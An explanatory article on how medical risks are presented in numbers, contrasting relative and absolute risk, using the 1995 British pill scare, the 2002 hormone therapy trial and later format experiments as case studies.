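# Why communication about medical risks fails: intuition, trust and the presentation of statistics

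## Expressing a medical risk in numbers, and what counts as failure

Medical risk communication is the work of telling people how likely an illness, a treatment or a test is to harm or help them, so that they can decide what to do. Doctors do it in consultations, regulators in leaflets, governments in vaccination campaigns, and journalists whenever they report a trial. It differs from public relations in its commitment to accuracy and its avoidance of spin, according to the editors of FDA's *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide for people who write such messages. (The US Food and Drug Administration published it, but the chapters give their authors' views and not the agency's.)

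An accurate message about a medical risk can still fail. The way the number is presented can mislead people, the message can contradict a strong intuition, or it can come from someone the audience does not believe. The presentation of the number is the easiest of these causes to examine because the arithmetic is short.

### One result, several numbers

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a plain-language summary from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses the example of a drug against osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that makes fractures more likely. In this example, 10% of people who don't take the drug break a hip within three years, compared with 5% of those who take it every day.

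The 10% is the *baseline risk*, the chance of an outcome without the intervention in a stated group over a stated time. In a trial, researchers estimate it from the control group, the participants who do not get the treatment. The other measures can be calculated from the two percentages.

- *Absolute risk reduction* (ARR) = baseline risk − risk with the intervention. Here, 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.
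- *Relative risk reduction* (RRR) = ARR ÷ baseline risk. Here, 5 ÷ 10 = 50%.
- *Number needed to treat* (NNT) = 1 ÷ ARR. Here, 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

An advertiser could therefore write that the drug halves the risk of a broken hip, and a sceptic that 20 people must take it for three years to prevent one fracture (an NNT of 20). Both would be right. On average, two of 20 untreated people would break a hip in that time, compared with one of 20 treated people. So of the 20 who take the drug, 18 would have avoided a fracture without it, one breaks a hip despite it, and one avoids a fracture because of it, but nobody can tell afterwards which person the drug helped.

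The ARR is also clearer when stated in percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages. Cochrane's summary describes the absolute reduction as "Five per cent less would suffer a fracture", which a reader could reasonably take to mean a cut of one twentieth, from 10% to 9.5%. "Five percentage points" rules out that reading. Because writers often put a percent sign on both absolute and relative reductions, people also compare them as if they were on the same scale, a mistake that *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* describes as common.

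Now suppose doctors give the same drug to much younger people, only 1 in 10,000 of whom would break a hip in three years without it, and it still halves the risk.

| | Original group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk over three years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Risk with the drug | 5% | 0.005% |
| RRR | 50% | 50% |
| ARR | 5 percentage points | 0.005 percentage points |
| NNT | 20 | 20,000 |

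The claim "halves the risk" is true in both columns, but in the right-hand column 20,000 people must take a daily drug for three years, with whatever side effects it has, to prevent one fracture. Rearranging the definition of the RRR gives ARR = baseline risk × RRR, so when the baseline risk is tiny, the ARR is tiny too, however large the RRR.

Relative figures have a legitimate use. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, point out that a relative effect usually carries over better than an absolute one from a trial to other groups of patients, because baseline risks vary a great deal with age, place and the way a trial recruits. For a single patient, they advise applying the relative effect to that patient's own baseline risk. They want journals to print both relative and absolute figures. CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials,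 also recommends giving both, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes. Yet of the 202 systematic reviews examined in *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects*, only 73 gave an absolute effect for the outcome that matters most to patients.

### A group, a time span and a comparison

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" as an example of an incomplete statement. The figure applies to people with pre-diabetes (raised blood sugar short of the disease) over one year, but a patient who hears only the short version may take it as a lifetime chance. The paper's other example is the antidepressant fluoxetine. A doctor who mentions a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem means that 30–50% of patients on the drug will have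 one, but some patients think the problem will arise in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

A number needed to treat (NNT) is almost meaningless without its patient group and time span, because both affect its size. Zaitoon and colleagues compare two trials of diabetes drugs that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Canagliflozin cut the share of patients with such an event from 12.2% to 9.9% over about 2.6 years, and albiglutide cut it from 9.0% to 7.1% over 1.6 years. The hazard ratios, which compare the rates of events in the two groups over the follow-up, were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the NNTs were 44 and 53. Canagliflozin's lower NNT doesn't show that it is the better drug, because its trial ran a year longer and enrolled patients with kidney disease and a higher baseline risk.

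A risk figure also needs a comparison. "Five per cent of people on the drug broke a hip" could be a good result or a bad one, depending on how many would have done so without it. The comparison should include the harms too, in the same unit. In ASCEND, a trial of aspirin in people with diabetes, aspirin lowered the risk of a serious vascular event, such as a heart attack, by 1.1 percentage points and raised the risk of major bleeding by 0.9 points. Together, the absolute reduction and the absolute increase show a patient how narrow the margin is. Relative figures could not, because each would have a different baseline.

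One way to keep the group in view is a *frequency format*, which gives a count out of a fixed number of people, such as 100 in 1,000 instead of 10%. The denominator has to stay the same across risks, because a reader comparing 1 in 50 with 1 in 100 has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, advise against "1 in x" altogether because it makes people rate a risk as higher than the same risk in another format. They describe the effect as small but consistent.

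Some of the trouble is with arithmetic. Trevena and colleagues cite a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the largest risk. About three quarters could not convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. Experts make mistakes too. In their table of definitions, Trevena and colleagues convert 30 in 10,000 to .003% instead of 0.3%.

### Three kinds of failure

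Writers on the subject often say that a message "did not work" without saying what it failed to do. A message can fail in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

People may *misunderstand the figure*, like the patient who applies the fluoxetine risk to individual encounters. Other cases are less clear. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), patients often regard a high score (20% or more) on FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, as low or intermediate. Some may have misread the number. Others may understand it but not share the doctor's idea of what counts as high, and explaining the percentage to them again will not help.

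People may also *choose against their own values*. The usual standard is the informed choice, which *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that is "based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the decision-maker's values and behaviourally implemented". The last condition, that the person actually carries out the choice, is easy to fall short of. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* surveyed 275 women about a prenatal test. Of the 217 who viewed the test favourably, 31 did not have it. The survey count doesn't show why, and bad information is only one possible reason.

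Omitting information can cause the same failure. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist writing in the FDA guide, describes an analysis of an operation on the neck arteries that lowers the risk of stroke but has risks of its own. The analysis estimated how many patients should decline the surgery after learning of each risk: 15% for death, 5% for stroke and 0.01% for broken teeth. A leaflet that focused on broken teeth and omitted death could be accurate and clear, yet still lead roughly one patient in seven to have an operation they would have refused.

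Misunderstanding does not always lead to a bad choice, however. Fischhoff also reports a study of the notice on American dietary supplements that the FDA has not approved the product. Some readers thought the agency was hostile to alternative medicine. Others thought the supplement worked so well that the agency tolerated its side effects. The men in the study were deciding whether to take saw palmetto, a herb that some use for an enlarged prostate. Their confusion appeared to do no harm, because none of them had enough faith in the herb to treat himself with it for long.

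Nobody has settled how to measure the second standard. Sprosen and colleagues examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on what an informed choice consists of or how to test for it. One of those reviews found 178 different measures. When two experiments give different results on whether a leaflet improved people's choices, they may have measured different things.

The remaining failure is that people *stop trusting the source*. Trust is the audience's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it; either can exist without the other. Someone who distrusts a health agency can fully understand its figure and still disregard it. Julie Downs, a psychologist and another contributor to the FDA guide, notes that people may dismiss a warning when they suspect an ulterior motive, such as fear of lawsuits. Her example is a drinking game whose cards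 tell players to take five drinks but also warn them not to play it with alcohol.

### Informing and persuading

Whether a message has failed depends on its aim. Noel Brewer, who wrote the guide's chapter on goals, distinguishes between sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. When the FDA learned that eggs from certain farms carried salmonella, it wanted shoppers to avoid those eggs, not weigh the pros and cons. For a man with a raised result on a prostate blood test, doctors did not know which treatment was best, and the choice depended on what he valued. A message to him would have succeeded if he understood his options, whatever he decided.

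In screening, the aim of persuading people conflicts with the aim of helping them make their own choice. Brewer argues that experts should clearly tell women to get cervical screening because it saves lives. The health service in England, by contrast, tells people that only they can decide whether to have a screening test, and *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* describes a broad consensus in the UK behind that view. Whether authorities should try to persuade people at all remains in dispute.

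Two trials on bowel cancer screening show that informing people better doesn't always lead more of them to be tested. *Effect of evidence based risk information on "informed choice" in colorectal cancer* (Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues, 2011) describes a German trial that gave 1,577 people either standard material or detailed information about the risks. Of those given the detailed version, 59.6% reached good knowledge, against 16.2% of those given the standard one. Uptake was almost the same, at 72.4% and 72.9% respectively, counting planned tests as well as completed ones. *Informed choice less effective in getting people to do bowel cancer test* (ecancer, 2011) reports an Australian trial of a decision aid, a booklet meant to help people weigh the options, among adults with low literacy and education. Its readers were better able to make an informed choice than readers of the government's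 booklet, but fewer of them did the test. A health minister with a target for uptake would have considered the aid a failure, even though it informed people better.

Conversely, people's decisions can change without their learning anything new about a risk. Brewer and his colleagues found that more parents agreed to a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, when the consent form asked about all teenage vaccines together than when it asked about the HPV vaccine alone.

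### Intention and behaviour

In a randomised message experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and then compare the groups. A clear difference between the groups is probably due to the message and not to differences between the readers. Most of these experiments measure only people's intentions, using a questionnaire straight after the reading, because tracking who later takes the pill or turns up for the test requires far more time and money.

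Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose for themselves whether to read the information. Downs mentions diners who read the calorie counts on a menu and then ate lighter meals than other diners. Perhaps the numbers changed what they ordered, but people who already watch their weight are also the most likely to read them.

Downs gives several reasons why intention is a weak measure of behaviour. People asked about smoking just after reading about its dangers can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. When they imagine the future, they also forget the small obstacles that will get in the way. The vaguer the intention, the worse it predicts behaviour. For example, a plan to give blood today at 3:15 in one's own building is a far better predictor than a general wish to help others.

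Changing how people see a risk may not change what they intend to do, either. Bonner and colleagues describe an experiment with "heart age", which turns a person's risk of heart disease into an age older or younger than their real one. People remembered it better than a five-year percentage but found it less credible. It also led those at low risk to overestimate their danger, and it did not make people more willing to see a doctor or change how they lived. The Cochrane review behind the hip fracture example pooled 35 studies and concluded that relative figures persuade people more than absolute ones do, but none of its 83 comparisons measured behaviour.

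## Two warnings in relative terms: the contraceptive pill in 1995 and hormone therapy in 2002

Experiments on risk figures seldom measure what people go on to do, but changes in behaviour were recorded after two official warnings. In October 1995 the British government's drug-safety advisers announced that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. In July 2002 American researchers stopped a trial of hormone tablets for women past the menopause and reported a 26% rise in breast cancer. Both relative figures came from careful research, and the absolute increases were small. Abortions rose in England and Wales in the year after the first warning, and millions of American women stopped taking hormones in the year after the second.

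### The pill warning

The combined pill contains two hormones, an oestrogen and a progestogen. "Third-generation" pills contain one of the newer progestogens, desogestrel or gestodene, while most older pills contain levonorgestrel. By 1995 about 1.5 million British women, half of all pill users, took a third-generation brand, according to the Labour MP Jeremy Bray in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1996).

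The doubts about these brands came from a World Health Organization (WHO) study in 17 countries, which compared 1,143 women who had had a clot in a vein with 2,998 similar women who had not. Such clots can travel to the lungs and kill. The British regulator, the Medicines Control Agency, heard of the findings in July and asked two other research teams for evidence on the same question. By early October, all three studies had results in the same direction. On 13 October the Committee on Safety of Medicines, the government's independent advisers, decided that doctors and the public had to be told before the journals published the studies.

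The announcement went wrong almost at once. The Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that officials had posted letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists on Wednesday 18 October and planned to tell the public on Thursday afternoon, once doctors had read the advice (Hansard, 1995). Reporters were ringing by nine on Thursday morning, so officials brought the announcement forward to midday. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, replied that some doctors had still heard nothing by the end of Friday and were relying on newspapers and television news.

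The advice was also hard to follow. In *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, the Chief Medical Officer, Calman (1995), told women to continue their current course and see a doctor before it ended. In its press release, the Committee told doctors that women on these pills should generally change brand. Meanwhile, one of the manufacturers flew in Walter Spitzer, who had led one of the three studies, and he criticised the Committee at a Heathrow press conference.

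### How large the risk was

The absolute figures behind the doubling were public within weeks, though they varied with the source. *The WHO Publishes Research Finding on Oral Contraceptives* (United Nations, 1995) gives the WHO's own estimates, and Bray gave Parliament somewhat higher ones. The psychologists Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer add the figure for pregnancy in their encyclopedia entry *Risk Communication*.

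| Clots per 100,000 women a year | United Nations | Bray, in Hansard | Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 3–4 | 5 | 10 |
| Older pill | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Third-generation pill | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy | not given | not given | 60 |

For a woman choosing between two pills, the baseline risk is the risk on the older one. The relative increase is 100% in every column, and the absolute increase is 10 to 15 clots per 100,000 women a year, or 0.010 to 0.015 percentage points. About 6,700 to 10,000 women would have to take a third-generation pill for a year, instead of an older one, for one more of them to have a clot. In a written answer to Parliament in December (Hansard, 1995), a junior health minister said that if every GP followed the Committee's advice, it would prevent about two deaths and 100 to 150 clots a year nationally.

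Dorrell's main reassurance was that these pills carried roughly half the clot risk of pregnancy. That comparison is a good reason to keep using contraception, but not to stay on a third-generation brand, because an older pill prevents pregnancy just as well.

### What women did

Most women on third-generation pills switched to another pill. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, analysed the prescribing records of 100 general practices. In six months the share of pill users on a third-generation brand fell from 53.4% to 18.1%, while the share on second-generation pills rose from 20.1% to 48.4%. The proportion of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any pill fell by only 3.5%. Women on the pill in October were no more likely to have stopped taking it six months later than pill users in the same period a year before.

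Conceptions nevertheless rose, which even a small fall in pill use could explain. If the 3.5% is a relative fall, about 100,000 fewer women were taking the pill, out of Britain's 3 million users, which is easily enough to produce tens of thousands of extra pregnancies. Existing users were not stopping at an unusual rate, so many of these women were probably young and had never started.

The warnings could also have led to pregnancies in other ways. Prescription records don't show whether women took their pills, so a woman who left hers in a drawer for two months would still count as a user. Martin and colleagues also recommended that doctors warn women in any future scare that the pill can fail if they change brands incorrectly. An official statistician's study, reported in The Independent, suggested that one in twenty pill users might have stopped because of the warnings, a less reassuring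 estimate than the one from the practices.

### Where the figure of 13,000 abortions comes from

Accounts of the pill scare usually add that it caused about 13,000 abortions. That figure is the difference between the totals for 1995 and 1996. The Department of Health's *Abortion Statistics, England and Wales* (2008) lists 154,315 abortions among residents in 1995 and 167,916 in 1996, a rise of 13,601, or 8.8%. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give the figure for the United Kingdom, but the table covers only England and Wales.

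The figure of 13,601 assumes that, without the warning, there would have been as many abortions in 1996 as in 1995. Abortions had fallen every year since 1990, by about 2,200 in 1995, so the excess would be larger if that trend had continued. But the count kept rising, to 170,145 in 1997 and 177,871 in 1998, long after most women had changed brand. Either the loss of confidence in the pill lasted for years or something else was also pushing the number up.

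Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, made a better comparison. They measured how monthly conceptions changed from before October 1995 to after it, and compared this with the change at the same time of year a year earlier. In the five months after the warning, conceptions were 7.4% higher than that comparison predicted, abortions 9.5% higher and births 6.9% higher. They found no jump when they repeated the test for October 1996 and October 1997, which had no warning. Women under 30 accounted for most of the effect, and among teenagers abortions rose by 12.7%. The timing is the weak point, because conceptions did not climb until about January 1996. It takes time to finish a packet and conceive, but a slow rise leaves more room for other causes than a sudden one.

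A rise of 9.5% over five months is roughly 6,000 extra abortions, or 1,200 a month. The Office for National Statistics estimated 10,000 in the first eight months, or 1,250 a month. The drug companies later cited the 10,000 figure in court, according to the legal news site Mondaq's *XYZ and others v Schering Organon and John Wyeth and Brother Ltd*. The figure of 13,601, spread over a year, is about 1,130 a month. The three estimates agree closely on the monthly excess and differ mainly in how many months they cover. The warning therefore very probably caused several thousand abortions, but 13,000 is a fair guess only if its effect lasted all year.

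However, these calculations measure the effect of the whole episode, not just the word "double". The leak, the uninformed doctors, the quarrelling experts and the advice to change brand all came in the same week, and nobody gave a comparison group the same news with different numbers. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer write that if women had known the absolute figures, "many unwanted pregnancies and subsequent abortions may have been avoided", which is plausible, but the evidence from 1995 cannot confirm it.

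### The clot risk was real

Del Bono and colleagues also write that later evidence "disproved" the clot findings, a claim that is too strong and that they base on one paper from 2000. In 2002 a High Court judge did reject the claims of women who had sued the manufacturers, finding that third-generation pills probably carried no extra risk, and that any increase was less than a doubling. But Dutch researchers who pooled the studies found that third-generation pills raised the risk to 1.7 times that of second-generation ones, according to The Pharma Letter's *Oral contraceptive clot link rears its head again*.

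In 2013, European regulators estimated 5 to 7 clots a year per 10,000 women on levonorgestrel pills and 9 to 12 per 10,000 on pills with desogestrel or gestodene. The ratio is a little under the doubling reported in 1995, but the absolute figures are several times the 1995 ones. A British woman told the absolute risk in 1995 would have heard a figure that was much too low.

Switching pills may have prevented some clots in France. After a scare over the same kinds of pill, use of the newer brands fell by 45% between 2012 and 2013. Hospital admissions for clots in the lung fell by 11%, or 341 cases, among women of childbearing age, but not among men of the same age or older women. Prescrire, a French bulletin on medicines, called this a notable advance for public health and asked why it had taken a media scare to achieve it.

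The British switch probably prevented clots too. If about two thirds of the women concerned changed brand, they avoided perhaps 65 to 100 clots a year by the minister's estimate. At 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies, even 30,000 extra pregnancies would cause fewer than 20 clots. The warning did more good than harm on clots alone, but it also led to pregnancies that many women had not wanted.

### The hormone trial of 2002

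Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that women's bodies stop making at menopause. It relieves hot flushes, but by the 1990s many American doctors also prescribed it for years to prevent heart disease, because women who took it had fewer heart attacks. Those women also tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative, a large programme funded by the US government, tested whether the therapy prevented heart disease by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily tablet of oestrogen plus progestin (a synthetic progestogen) or to a placebo.

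The trial was due to run until 2005. On 31 May 2002 its safety monitors recommended stopping, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance and the harms together outweighed the benefits. The investigators announced the result on 9 July. Their report in the medical journal *JAMA* gave these rates:

| Cases per 10,000 women a year | Placebo | Hormones | Difference | Relative change |
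|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 30 | 38 | 8 more | +26% |
| Heart attack or coronary death | 30 | 37 | 7 more | +29% |
| Stroke | 21 | 29 | 8 more | +41% |
| Clot in the lung | 8 | 16 | 8 more | +113% |
| Bowel cancer | 16 | 10 | 6 fewer | −37% |
| Hip fracture | 15 | 10 | 5 fewer | −34% |

The relative changes are hazard ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded rates. Deaths were almost equal in the two groups. The 113% rise in lung clots looks more than four times as bad as the 26% rise in breast cancer, but in absolute terms each is an increase of eight women in 10,000.

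The government's announcement contained both relative and absolute figures. Journalists and patients mostly remembered the 26% increase in breast cancer, and prescriptions fell sharply. In the first half of 2003, American pharmacies dispensed 66% fewer prescriptions of Prempro, the combined tablet from the trial, than in the first half of 2002. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by a third, although the Women's Health Initiative was still testing that drug in a separate trial of women who had had a hysterectomy. That trial's results, published in 2004, showed more strokes but no increase in breast cancer.

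American breast cancer rates dropped by almost 7% in 2003. Some researchers attributed this to the fall in hormone use, since the hormones may speed the growth of existing tumours. Others pointed out that fewer women were having mammograms, which would also lower the number of diagnoses.

### The dispute over age and the 2025 label change

The average participant was 63, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, and only a third of the women were under 60. Critics argued that the findings did not apply to a woman of 51 with hot flushes. In 2007 the investigators pooled their two trials and sorted the women by time since menopause. Women less than ten years past menopause had 6 fewer coronary events per 10,000 a year with hormones than with placebo, while those 20 or more years past it had 17 more. The reduction could have been due to chance, and the trend was weaker when the investigators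 sorted the women by age. The extra risk of stroke did not clearly depend on age or time since menopause.

Breast cancer is an exception to this pattern, because women in the trial who began the combined tablets soon after menopause still had a higher risk. Some analyses found a larger increase for them than for women who began later. Over about 20 years of follow-up, the relative increase in the trial as a whole was 28%, and by then it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

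After the 2002 results, the FDA required boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on every oestrogen product for menopause. They covered heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia, and appeared even on low-dose vaginal creams, from which very little oestrogen reaches the blood. On 10 November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove the warnings on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. It kept the warning on cancer of the womb lining for products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. Officials cited the age of the trial's participants and its use of a formulation that few women now take. They also called the 2002 rise in breast cancer statistically non-significant, which was arguable at the time but is hard to reconcile with the longer follow-up.

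Many specialists had for years wanted the boxed warning removed from vaginal oestrogen, and few objected to that part. Critics objected to the breadth of the change and to the FDA's reliance on a panel of invited experts in July 2025, many of them known supporters of hormone therapy, instead of a formal advisory committee. They also objected to the benefits the government advertised. According to the announcement, women who started early might cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. These are relative reductions without a baseline, and they rely on observational comparisons like those that had misled doctors before the trial. In women of 65 and over, the trial had found 23 more cases of probable dementia per 10,000 a year with the combined tablets. It did not test the effect on dementia in younger women.

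### Both warnings in absolute figures

The 1995 warning could have read:

> Out of 100,000 women who take one of these seven brands for a year, about 20 to 30 will have a blood clot in a vein. Out of 100,000 who take an older pill, 10 to 15 will. Most women can lower their risk by switching to an older pill. Keep taking your current pill until your doctor has told you how to switch without a gap.

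Ann Furedi, a birth-control campaigner, argued in The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* that the Health Department could have presented the findings as good news. Her argument had some basis, because the Committee's letter had reported lower risks for second-generation pills than earlier research had found.

Absolute figures might not have calmed people. Controlled experiments show that relative figures make the same effect look larger, but some women did have the absolute figures. *Prudence and the pill, revisited*, a leader in The Independent, reported that about 450 of the 1.5 million users would have a clot each year, and about 250 if they all changed brand. Numbers would not have satisfied everyone. When Dorrell compared the pills with pregnancy, the Labour MP Alice Mahon told him to stop "messing about with statistics" and suggested withdrawing any pill that carried a risk. Different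 wording would also not have got the letters to doctors before the news reached their patients.

The 2002 warning could have read:

> Out of 10,000 women who took these tablets for a year, 38 developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 30 out of 10,000 who took a placebo. The tablets also led to 7 more heart attacks or coronary deaths, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lung, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer broken hips. Most of the women were over 60. The tablets are not recommended for protecting your heart. If you take them for hot flushes, your doctor can help you decide whether the relief is worth these risks.

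This version might have kept more women with severe symptoms on treatment and saved some women taking only oestrogen from needless alarm. Women who took hormones to protect their hearts would still have had good reason to stop, because the trial found no such protection to justify even a small harm.

The yearly rate can also understate the harm to someone who takes a drug for years. Over the 5.2 years of the trial, there were about 42 extra breast cancers per 10,000 women who took the tablets, or one in every 240. About 6 million American women were taking the combination in 2002, which at the trial's rates meant nearly 5,000 extra breast cancers a year.

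## Experiments that state the same benefit in relative and absolute terms

Nobody can tell from the warnings of 1995 and 2002 how much the wording alone mattered, but randomised message experiments can isolate it.

### The mushroom story on the BBC news site

Most of these experiments use invented drugs and volunteers who know they are in a study. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a real news story. For just over a day in March 2019, the BBC ran two versions of an article about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Readers of one version learned that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%, compared with eating less than one. Readers of the other learned that about 9 in 100 people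 who ate the larger amount had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate the smaller amount. The rest of the text was identical. A link at the end led to a survey, so readers didn't know about the experiment until they had finished the article.

The researchers analysed answers from 1,093 people. They asked some to repeat the figures they had read and others to convert them, so that a person who had read "50%" might have to say how many people in 100 develop the condition with and without mushrooms. The main comparison is between these two groups:

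| | Read "50%" and estimated the two risks | Read "19 in 100" and "9 in 100" and recalled them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 189 | 313 |
| Median answers (true values 19 and 9) | 17 and 9 | 19 and 9 |
| Median error, few mushrooms | 11 points | 0 |
| Median error, many mushrooms | 6 points | 0 |

The median (middle) estimates of those who read "50%" were almost right because overestimates balanced underestimates. But 97% of these readers gave wrong estimates, and 30 of the 189 gave figures in which mushrooms *raised* the risk. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the errors would balance for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, since few readers have any idea of such a baseline.

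The experiment's design favours the absolute version, because one group had to remember two numbers while the other had to infer two numbers that were not in its article. It does show how large the error is when readers are given only "50%", since a typical reader missed the true value of 19% by 11 points. Readers of the absolute version also did badly at converting in the other direction. When asked for the percentage reduction, they most often answered 10%, the difference in points, instead of 53%, though the researchers admit that their question was ambiguous.

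The ratings matter more for editors. Journalists often prefer relative figures because they are short and striking, but readers found the two versions equally interesting and easy to understand. People rated the relative version as harder to understand only if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, perhaps because they then noticed what they had not learned.

The sample was unusual. About 80% had a degree, the average age was 52, and all had read to the end and clicked. The randomisation was also imperfect, because readers whose browser settings blocked it all saw the absolute version. The experiment covered a single story and ran more than seven years before publication, and the survey didn't ask whether anyone now planned to eat mushrooms. Neither format can correct a weak claim. Both versions used the words "lowered the chances", but the underlying Singapore study compared people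 at one point in time and could not show that the mushrooms caused the difference.

### Two descriptions of one drug

Earlier experiments tested how omitting the baseline risk affects people's choices. Farmer and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which 470 outpatients chose between two equally effective drugs for a serious hypothetical disease. One drug's benefit was described in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. About 57% of the patients chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the other. Only about one in six considered the drugs equally good.

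Further questions suggested that the patients made this error because they ignored the baseline risk and treated it as 100%, the only baseline at which a relative risk reduction (RRR) of 50% is also an absolute risk reduction (ARR) of 50 percentage points. Even when given the baseline risk, only 28% could identify the correct absolute benefit.

Doctors react in much the same way. In a 2011 trial that Farmer and colleagues also describe, doctors and patients read about a new drug that reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing ones. Among doctors, 68% of those who read about an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 94% of those who read the same result as a relative reduction. The figures for patients were 67% and 90%. Another group of doctors read about the increase in survival instead of the fall in deaths, and only 52% of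 them called the drug effective. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a report in the newsletter of the American College of Physicians, adds that people judged most accurately when they had all three figures.

However, the drug in this trial did save lives, so the 94% were not mistaken. The trial shows that the format can shift professional opinion by 26 percentage points, but not which opinion was better.

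Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, found an even wider gap among Swedish GPs, who voted with keypads during lectures. Asked to imagine themselves as the patient, 68% would take a drug that halved their ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Only 18% would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect. In a second example, agreement fell from 86% to 16%. The design is weak because the same audience answered both questions, always with the relative version first, and the second version switched both from relative to absolute and from dying to surviving. Those flaws could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain falls as large as 50 and 70 points.

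The review article *What do we know about communicating risk?* reports that few patients with high blood pressure refused a drug for it when they had read the relative risk reduction. The refusal rate was 23% with the absolute risk reduction (ARR), 32% with the number needed to treat (NNT), and 56% when patients learned their own probability of benefiting.

Relative figures can also make harms look larger, as critics of the pill and hormone warnings assumed. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, telephoned 952 adults in Michigan about a hypothetical drug for a bone disease. Two thirds would have recommended it to a female friend. Fewer would recommend it once they heard that it raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was larger when they heard the increase in relative terms. This scenario is close to that of the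 2002 hormone warnings, but a later review left the survey out of its synthesis because of weaknesses in the survey's statistical testing.

### The average effect

Experiments measure persuasion on different scales, such as a yes-or-no answer, a mark out of seven or a sum of money. To pool the results, the Cochrane review used the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. A value of 0 means the groups gave the same average answer, and a value of 1 means their averages lie one standard deviation apart.

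| First format compared with second | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR with ARR | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| RRR with NNT | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| ARR with NNT | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a value of 0.66 means that a typical person who read the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. The value of 0.41 for perceived size means that the typical reader of the relative figure judged the benefit to be larger than about two thirds of the other group did. The estimate for understanding is close to zero, so there is no sign that people understood the relative figures better, but its margin of error runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

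The pooled results were the same for health professionals and for the public. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the experiments measured substitutes for real decisions. None of the comparisons measured behaviour, so the 0.66 describes what people said about a drug, usually an imaginary one. The reviewers stopped searching in October 2007, so their figures leave out later experiments.

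### Pictures, stories and denominators

A newer review, the Making Numbers Meaningful project, extracted 1,119 findings from 316 papers on communicating probabilities in health, published up to 2020. Each finding compares two formats on one outcome in one study. Pairs of reviewers gave each finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, based on factors such as sample size and design, and then checked how far similar findings agreed. They did not pool effect sizes.

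They graded evidence as *strong* when at least two credible findings, one or more of them highly credible, agreed almost without exception. *Moderate* evidence was less credible or less consistent, and *weak* evidence could be a single good finding. Evidence was *insufficient* when there were too few findings or they conflicted. "Strong" therefore describes agreement between studies, not the size of the effect, and two findings can be enough.

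In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) graded the evidence as strong that relative figures make a benefit seem larger and that they increase people's intention to act. The grade for perceived size is based on two findings. The grade for intention is based on 17, of which 14 showed the effect and three showed no significant difference.

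The effect on intention held whether the relative figure appeared alone or with other statistics. Printing relative and absolute figures together, as CONSORT and others commonly advise, gives readers more information than either figure alone, but the relative figure can still make them more inclined to choose the treatment.

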